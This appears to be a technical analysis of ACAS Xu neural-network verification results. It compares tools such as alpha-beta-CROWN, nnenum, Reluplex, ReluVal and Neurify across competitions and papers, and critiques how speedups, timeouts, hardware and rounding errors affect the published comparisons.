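| Instance | Result | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 2, N3,3 | Holds | 12.9 | 18.1 | 13.1 | 43.0 | 67.0 |
| Property 2, N4,2 | Holds | 3.9 | 8.1 | 25.4 | 14.3 | 67.9 |
| Property 2, N5,3 | Violated | 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.2 | – | 14.6 |
| Property 7, N1,9 | Violated | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | – | – |
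| Property 9, N3,3 | Holds | 2.2 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 13.0 | 20.0 |

Only five of the 13 tools proved property 2 on N3,3 within the time limit. CORA failed on that instance but proved the property on N4,2 in 29 seconds. Which network took longer depended on the tool. On N3,3, alpha-beta-CROWN took three times as long as on N4,2, while PyRAT took half as long.

The GPU tool alpha-beta-CROWN was 5 times as fast as nnenum on the N3,3 proof and 17 times as fast on the N4,2 proof, although the two tools also use different algorithms. Its times were somewhat longer than in its developers' own tests, which used an RTX 4090, a faster card than the A10G. In those tests, the versions with clipping took 7 to 9 seconds on N3,3 and about 3 seconds on N4,2.

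On N4,2, nnenum's proof took more than four times as long as in 2020, when Bak et al. reported about 15 seconds on a server with 48 cores. The competition machine's 64 virtual cores probably correspond to 32 physical ones, but that alone would not explain the slowdown. The newer version also tries an approximation before each split, which wastes time if the attempts keep failing. The published results do not show whether this is the cause.

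Most of the ACAS Xu instances from 2017 have become easy. Reluplex spent 50 hours on property 6, while Vibecheck finished it in 8.4 seconds, PyRAT in 10.3 and nnenum in 36.4. CORA and NNV did not finish it.

On property 7, which had taken Neurify nine minutes, alpha-beta-CROWN found a violation in 0.4 seconds. NeuralSAT, nnenum, Bright and SobolBox found none, although each settled more than 150 other instances. ReluVal had needed almost four hours to find the violation of property 2 on N5,3, and NeuralSAT did not find it within the time limit in 2026. Finding such violations quickly probably depends more on a good search for counterexamples than on tight bounds.

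### Wrong answers and lucky ones

Three tools received penalties on ACAS Xu in 2026. All 46 of Agate's penalties were on violated instances. Shriver attributes them to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which made the counterexamples invalid. Agate's search may have found real violations, but the competition can only judge a tool's output.

ACT received its penalties for properties 5, 9 and 10, which hold according to the other tools, so it must have claimed violations that failed the check. The unsafe set of each of these properties has several pieces. A fault in handling such sets would explain all three errors, but this is only a guess.

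nnenum was penalized for its result on property 2 of N1,5, which the network violates. Either nnenum claimed a proof or its counterexample failed the check, but the results do not show which. The violation seems hard to find, since NeuralSAT and SobolBox did not solve the instance and ACT needed 76 seconds. Without the penalty, nnenum would have had 1,830 points and tied with NeuralSAT, but it came eighth despite being the fastest tool on most proofs.

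Results counted as proofs in the competition can include correct guesses. SobolBox earned 1,150 points, with no penalty, for reporting that 115 properties hold, but it had not proved any of them. It searches for the highest and lowest outputs and answers UNSAT if those it finds satisfy the property, which its developer calls a high-confidence but unsound result. All 115 answers agree with those of complete tools, but the same method gave two wrong answers on a benchmark of image-generating networks in the same competition.

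The winning tool, Alpha-beta-CROWN, also made one error, which lost it 150 points on SoundnessBench. Its own developers created that benchmark by hiding counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. The ACAS Xu set has no counterexamples hidden this way, but many independent programs have now given the same answers on its instances, which is a different safeguard against errors.

### Comparing one year with another

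Annual results can mislead as a measure of progress, even though the ACAS Xu instances stay the same. Three instances from property 3 show this. The table lists the lowest time of any tool, in seconds.

| Instance | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Property 3, N2,4 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Property 3, N2,5 | 1.21 | 0.15 |
| Property 3, N2,6 | 1.20 | 0.07 |

The 2026 times are shorter than those in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* by close to one second in every row, which is about what nnenum needs to start. The 2024 times therefore probably include start-up, and the underlying calculation may not have become any faster, even though the 2026 time on the first instance is almost 100 times shorter.

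Measured start-up times also vary between reports. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code on the same type of machine, yet its start-up time fell from 5.9 seconds to 3.2. Unless one of the listings is out of date, something other than the tool changed. CORA's start-up time fell from 10.9 seconds to 1.0, and PyRAT's rose from 6.0 to 7.5 when its team moved from the CPU machine to the GPU machine. These changes are larger than most of the ACAS Xu solve times.

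The number of instances solved in the standard set no longer distinguishes the leading tools, and the competition has begun to add harder variants. One of these, ReluSplitter, contains existing networks, some from ACAS Xu, rewritten as equivalent networks with more unstable neurons. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 120 of its instances, while PyRAT solved 94.

Two other new benchmarks are based on ACAS Xu and use a property format that can refer to several networks or to several runs of one network. The first tests monotonicity. The property is violated in all 50 instances, and four tools found every violation. The second is called "isomorphic". Of the three tools that tied on the original set, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 50 of its instances, PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck solved 38.

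## Hardware, timeouts and averages: how fair the published speedups are

Recent competitions ran every tool on machines of equal cost. Most claims about how far verification times have fallen predate these competitions and come from developers who timed their own tool against an earlier one. Wang and colleagues report an average speedup of 200 times over Reluplex in the ReluVal paper, and average speedups of 20 times over ReluVal and 5,000 times over Reluplex in the Neurify paper. Both papers list the time for each of their 15 properties, so anyone can recalculate the averages.

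### One table, several averages

Over the 15 properties, Reluplex ran for 1,513,100 seconds (17.5 days), ReluVal for 177,844 (49 hours) and Neurify for 19,301 (5.4 hours). Dividing these totals gives speedups of 8.5 for ReluVal over Reluplex, 9.2 for Neurify over ReluVal and 78 for Neurify over Reluplex. Other ways of averaging the same times give very different results:

| Average | Reluplex ÷ ReluVal | ReluVal ÷ Neurify | Reluplex ÷ Neurify |
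|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of total times | 8.5 | 9.2 | 78 |
| Median of the 15 ratios | 107 | 10 | 1,086 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 2,300 | 16 | 14,200 |
| Arithmetic mean, weighted by number of networks | 216 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Published average | 200 | 20 | 5,000 |

Two properties show why the results differ so much. On property 2, ReluVal took 117,243 seconds and Reluplex 123,420, a ratio of 1.05. On property 12, ReluVal took 0.104 seconds and Reluplex 2,556, a ratio of 24,580. The ratio of the total times is 1.07, because property 2 accounts for nearly all the time. The arithmetic mean of the two ratios is about 12,300, because property 12's ratio accounts for nearly all of their sum. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 161.

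The ratio of total times measures how much sooner the whole set of proofs finishes. It depends mostly on the slowest properties, and property 2 alone took 66% of ReluVal's time. The geometric mean describes the speedup on a typical property, counting each property equally however long it takes. It is also consistent, since swapping the two tools changes a mean speedup of 120 to exactly 1/120.

The arithmetic mean of ratios lacks this consistency. If we divide ReluVal's time by Reluplex's for each property, the 15 fractions average 12%, which suggests a speedup of 8 instead of 2,300. The arithmetic mean is also very sensitive to small changes in very short running times. If ReluVal had taken a tenth of a second longer on property 12, the mean would have fallen from 2,300 to 1,500, while the ratio of totals would still be 8.5.

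Neither paper explains how its average was calculated, but the weighted mean comes close to two of the three published figures. It counts each property's ratio once for every network tested, so property 1 counts 45 times and property 6 once. If that was the method, property 12 contributes 140 of the 216, though it is only one of the 176 instances. No average in the table comes close to 5,000. The arithmetic mean without property 6 is the nearest simple calculation, at about 4,500.

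### The choice of properties

ReluVal's speedup varies greatly between groups of properties:

| Properties | Instances | Ratio of totals, Reluplex ÷ ReluVal | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 163 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 5 to 10 | 6 | 20 | 208 |
| 11 to 15 | 7 | 286 | 630 |

ReluVal's developers added properties 11 to 15, and their tool did best on those. This doesn't prove that they picked favourable ones. Each new property covers only one or two networks, so a single extreme result can determine its ratio, whereas it would have less effect on a total over 42 networks. Properties 5 to 10, which the developers inherited, also have much higher ratios than the first four. But a plain average over all 15 properties gives 11/15 of the weight to just 13 instances.

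The developers also left N4,2 and N5,3 out of property 2 because Reluplex had supposedly returned false counterexamples for them, but N5,3 does violate the property. When Yang and colleagues reran the tools on N5,3, Reluplex found a violation in 89 seconds and ReluVal took 13,524 seconds, so leaving it out removed one of Reluplex's best results. In the same rerun, the two omitted networks took up 76% of ReluVal's time on property 2.

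The omission may instead have made Neurify's speedup of 7 over ReluVal on property 2 too low. Neurify's test covered all 178 instances, which suggests that its total for that property includes the two difficult networks, while the totals for the older tools do not.

Property 1 favours tools that calculate bounds, because its limit of 1,500 is so high that even a very loose bound can prove the property. nnenum's developers, whose tool did badly on property 1, also object that the absolute score has no practical meaning, because the system only compares scores with each other. But the property dates from 2017, before any of these tools existed, so nobody chose it to favour them. Without property 1, the ratio of totals falls from 78 to 57 for Neurify and from 8.5 to 6.6 for ReluVal.

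### What a timeout hides

Reluplex ran out of time on at least one network for properties 1, 7, 13 and 14, so every average in the first table that involves Reluplex is a lower bound. These four properties account for 58% of its total. The bounds depend partly on the time limits the developers chose. They stopped Reluplex after 48 hours on property 13 and report a speedup of more than 1,166. With the 24-hour limit they apparently used for property 7, the same experiment would have given a speedup of more than 583.

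Property 8 probably belongs on this list too, because Reluplex's time is 43,200.01 seconds, a hundredth of a second over 12 hours. In 2017 Reluplex needed 40,102 seconds to find the violation. It ran 12 to 24% longer on the ReluVal developers' machine on the other properties that allow a comparison, so property 8 should have taken between 44,900 and 49,700 seconds there, just past a 12-hour limit. If so, the true speedup is at most about 1,230 instead of the published 1,069, so the missing timeout mark makes little difference.

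Reluplex's "more than 5 days" on property 1 is a total over 45 networks, or 2.7 hours per network, compared with about five minutes for ReluVal. It is unclear how this total treats timeouts. In 2017 Reluplex took 394,517 seconds on the 41 networks it finished. If those runs took 12 to 24% longer in the ReluVal test, they alone would have taken at least 440,000 seconds. The published total for all 45 is 443,561 seconds, which leaves almost no time for the networks that timed out. Wang and colleagues may have used a shorter limit or left out some of the unfinished runs. They note only that the limits differed between properties.

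Timeouts can be counted in two ways even within one table. Yang and colleagues set a limit of five hours and list NNV's total time as more than 711,271 seconds on property 1 and more than 370 seconds on property 2. NNV timed out on 31 networks for each property. The larger total counts each timeout as 18,000 seconds, while the smaller leaves them out. Someone who overlooked the timeout column would conclude that NNV was 76 times as fast as ReluVal on property 2.

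Their table for individual networks shows how much a time limit can distort a speedup. On property 1, Reluplex finished 28 networks in 156,208 seconds, and ReluVal took 79 seconds on the same 28, a speedup of about 2,000. Reluplex timed out on the other 17, which ReluVal finished in 388 seconds. Counting each timeout as five hours gives a speedup of 790 on these harder networks and 990 on all 45. The true speedup may well be higher on the harder networks than on the easier ones, but this calculation makes it look lower.

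### Many cores against one

Reluplex used one thread, Neurify eight cores, and ReluVal either eight or 16, since its paper gives both numbers. If all cores were busy throughout, the total processor time over the 15 properties was:

| Tool | Cores | Wall-clock seconds | Core-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 1,513,100 | 1,513,100 |
| ReluVal | 8 | 177,844 | 1,422,752 |
| ReluVal | 16 | 177,844 | 2,845,504 |
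| Neurify | 8 | 19,301 | 154,408 |

So ReluVal may have used as much processor time as Reluplex, or nearly twice as much, and its advantage in total time in the original test could come entirely from the extra cores. The extra cores can't fully explain its advantage on the typical property, where dividing the geometric mean speedup of 120 by 16 still leaves a factor of 7.5. Neurify used about a tenth of Reluplex's processor time in total, and dividing its geometric mean speedup by eight leaves a factor of 150.

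These calculations underrate the newer tools, because extra cores are never fully used. Eight cores made Marabou about four times as fast on properties 3 and 4, and 12 threads on six cores made nnenum three to five times as fast.

Whether the comparison is unfair depends on what the user needs. Someone with 45 networks to check could run 16 copies of Reluplex at once, which would cut the time for property 1 from five days to about eight hours, compared with four hours for ReluVal. Running several copies would not speed up a single proof, such as property 6. ReluVal can use many cores on one proof, which is a real advantage of its algorithm.

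The Neurify paper's times for Reluplex and ReluVal match those in the ReluVal paper to the hundredth of a second on all 15 properties. Repeated runs are very unlikely to agree this closely, so Wang and colleagues almost certainly copied the older times instead of measuring them again. They may therefore have run Neurify on a different machine. But Neurify had no more cores than ReluVal, so unless it ran on a much faster processor, the copying probably didn't exaggerate its speedup.

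Single processors of that period differed little in speed. Reluplex took 28,156 seconds to prove property 3 in 2017, 35,040 in the ReluVal developers' test and 28,454 in the rerun by Yang and colleagues, which included three more networks that took only seconds. The slowest test took about 25% longer than the fastest, which is negligible next to speedups of 100 or 1,000 times.

### What an outside test found

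Yang and colleagues were promoting their own tool, based on face lattices, but had no stake in whether Reluplex or ReluVal was faster. They ran both on an Intel Core i7-6700, with one thread for Reluplex and eight for ReluVal. That chip has four physical cores, each able to run two threads.

| Property | Speedup in the ReluVal paper | Speedup in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 30 | more than 989 |
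| 2 | 1 | more than 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 37 |
| 4 | 32 | 212 |

ReluVal ran far faster when other researchers reran it than in its developers' own test. Reluplex's times barely changed, so the difference must come from ReluVal. The rerun used a later copy of the program, and its totals for properties 1, 3 and 4 fell from 14,603, 19,019 and 442 seconds to 467, 759 and 56, close to Neurify's 459, 601 and 55. The developers may have added Neurify's sloping lines to the public version of ReluVal, although Yang and colleagues don't mention this. In that case, later papers that compare a new tool with "ReluVal" are comparing it with something closer to Neurify.

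ReluVal's settings also affected its times. It has a quick mode that searches for counterexamples but cannot prove anything, and a slower mode that can do both. On the developers' advice, Yang and colleagues ran the quick mode first and used the slower one only where the quick one found no counterexample. This took about 6,170 seconds in total on the 34 networks that the ReluVal developers kept for property 2, compared with 117,243 in the original test. Putting the shorter time into the original table raises ReluVal's ratio of totals from 8.5 to 23.

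Marabou's parallel mode gave mixed results when Yang and colleagues ran it with default settings on eight threads. It was faster than the ordinary single-threaded version on properties 1 and 2, taking 99,754 seconds on property 1 instead of more than 335,933. On the other two properties it was about three times slower, taking more than 56,322 seconds instead of 19,466 on property 3, and 25,110 instead of 8,470 on property 4. In the same year, Wu and colleagues, who helped develop Marabou, needed only about 4,900 and 1,500 seconds for these two properties on eight cores. Their version may have been newer, and they had tuned its parameters on a sample of their benchmarks. Yang and colleagues point out that the best settings differ from network to network, so a user with a new network would probably not find them on the first try.

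#### No tool was always fastest

The times for individual networks also show which tool a user should have chosen for each instance. In the counts below, the face-lattice method's times for property 2 include computing the output sets, which Yang and colleagues had reused from property 1.

| Property | ReluVal fastest | Face lattices fastest | Reluplex fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
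| 2 | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 13 | 0 |

On property 3, ReluVal was the fastest tool on 32 of the 45 networks but took longer in total than the face-lattice method, 759 seconds against 511. Three networks took up three quarters of ReluVal's time. Reluplex, the oldest tool in the test, was the fastest on two networks that violate property 2. A user who ran several tools at once and stopped at the first answer would have finished much sooner than with any single tool. For property 2 on N5,3, the wait would have been 89 seconds instead of almost four hours.

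### Start-up time and tuning

In the 2020 comparison with Neurify, nnenum's start-up time of 0.6 seconds adds up to 108 seconds over 180 instances. Its developers argue that the slow instances are the interesting ones and that 0.6 seconds is irrelevant for those. On easy instances, however, start-up time determines the result. If two programs each need 0.05 seconds for verification and one takes another 0.6 seconds to start, the other is measured as 13 times as fast.

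The same comparison gave ERAN an advantage on property 9. ERAN's developers supplied settings that split the input region into 6,300 pieces before verification began. The measured time doesn't include the work of finding that number, probably by trying others. ERAN therefore looks faster than it would be on an unfamiliar property, but nnenum was still faster, so the advantage doesn't weaken the comparison's conclusion.

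ACAS Xu as a whole raises the same problem, because researchers have tested on the same 45 networks since 2017. A developer can try an idea on all of them, keep it if it helps, and publish the improvement measured on those same networks. Teams in the annual competition have to fix their settings before the final tests, but this doesn't stop them from tuning to instances that are the same every year. nnenum's developers defend their choice of benchmark by pointing out that the networks resemble others used for control tasks, and that the measurements already took more than five days. A good check would be to test the tools on newly trained networks with five inputs that no developer has seen.

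### Speed and rounding errors

Some of the time differences come from how the tools handle rounding error. ReluVal and Neurify use 32-bit numbers and round every bound outward, which takes extra work that neither paper measures. Reluplex and nnenum don't round outward.

Rounding errors can lead a verifier to prove a false property. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so the computer stores 16,777,216 + 1 as 16,777,216. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and subtracts it again in the next layer. In exact arithmetic, an input of 1 comes out as 1, but with ordinary 32-bit rounding it comes out as 0. A verifier that makes this error could prove that the output stays below 0.5, which is false for the exact network. With outward rounding, the verifier calculates that the sum lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 and the output between 0 and 2, so it can't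 prove the false property.

Anyone who wanted to deceive a verifier could put such constants into a network. The ACAS Xu networks come from ordinary training, so deliberate deception is not a concern, but rounding can still produce wrong answers when an output is very close to a limit.

A wrong answer can also make a solve time misleading. On property 2 for network N1,7, Reluplex stopped after 4,759 seconds with a false counterexample, while Marabou took 9,585 seconds to prove that the property holds. The times alone make Reluplex look about twice as fast.

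Some contradictions between tools come from rounding, but one looks like a copying error in a results table rather than a mistake by the verifier. For property 2 on N1,5, Yang and colleagues list a proof by ReluVal, although every other tool in their table that finished found a violation. The listed time of 387.48 seconds is identical to the one for N1,8, and ReluVal's published total is correct only if N1,5 took about 41 seconds. The paper's summary also counts one proof fewer than the detailed list.

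### How much cores and newer processors explain

The 42 proofs of property 3 can be used to separate the effect of hardware from that of algorithms, because nnenum was timed on them with one thread and with many.

| Test | Total seconds | Speedup over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, 2017, one thread | 28,156 | – |
| nnenum, 2020, one thread | 305 | 92 |
| nnenum, 2020, 12 threads | 90 | 3.4 |
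| The same run without start-up time | 65 | 1.4 |
| nnenum, 2026, 64 virtual cores, without start-up time | 17 | 3.8 |

Altogether, the time fell by a factor of about 1,650. Using 12 threads contributed a factor of 3.4. The last factor of 3.8 combines more cores, a different processor and the approximation step that nnenum gained after 2020. Even if we credit all of that last factor to hardware, cores and processors account for a factor of 13 since the single-threaded run. The factor of 92 may also include some hardware, since nobody knows which machine Reluplex used in 2017. If the laptop that ran nnenum was twice as fast as that machine, hardware accounts for a factor of 26, and better algorithms and programming account for about 60.

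The number of cores matters more for the hardest proofs. For property 2 on N4,2, nnenum took 655 seconds with one thread on a laptop and 15 seconds on a server with 48 cores, a factor of 44. Reluplex reached the five-hour limit on this instance in the rerun, so nnenum's single-threaded run was at least 27 times as fast. The known speedup from hardware is therefore larger here than the known speedup from the algorithm, although the algorithm's true speedup may be greater than 27 because Reluplex did not finish.

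The strongest evidence that hardware is not the main explanation comes from DPNeurifyFV, the descendant of Neurify that Kern and colleagues ran on a single thread of a processor from 2011. Reluplex took 435,148 seconds for the 125 proofs it completed on properties 1, 3 and 4. DPNeurifyFV completed at least 127 of the 129 possible proofs on those properties, and all its proofs, including some on property 2, took 40 seconds in total. It was more than 10,000 times faster without extra cores, a GPU or a newer processor.
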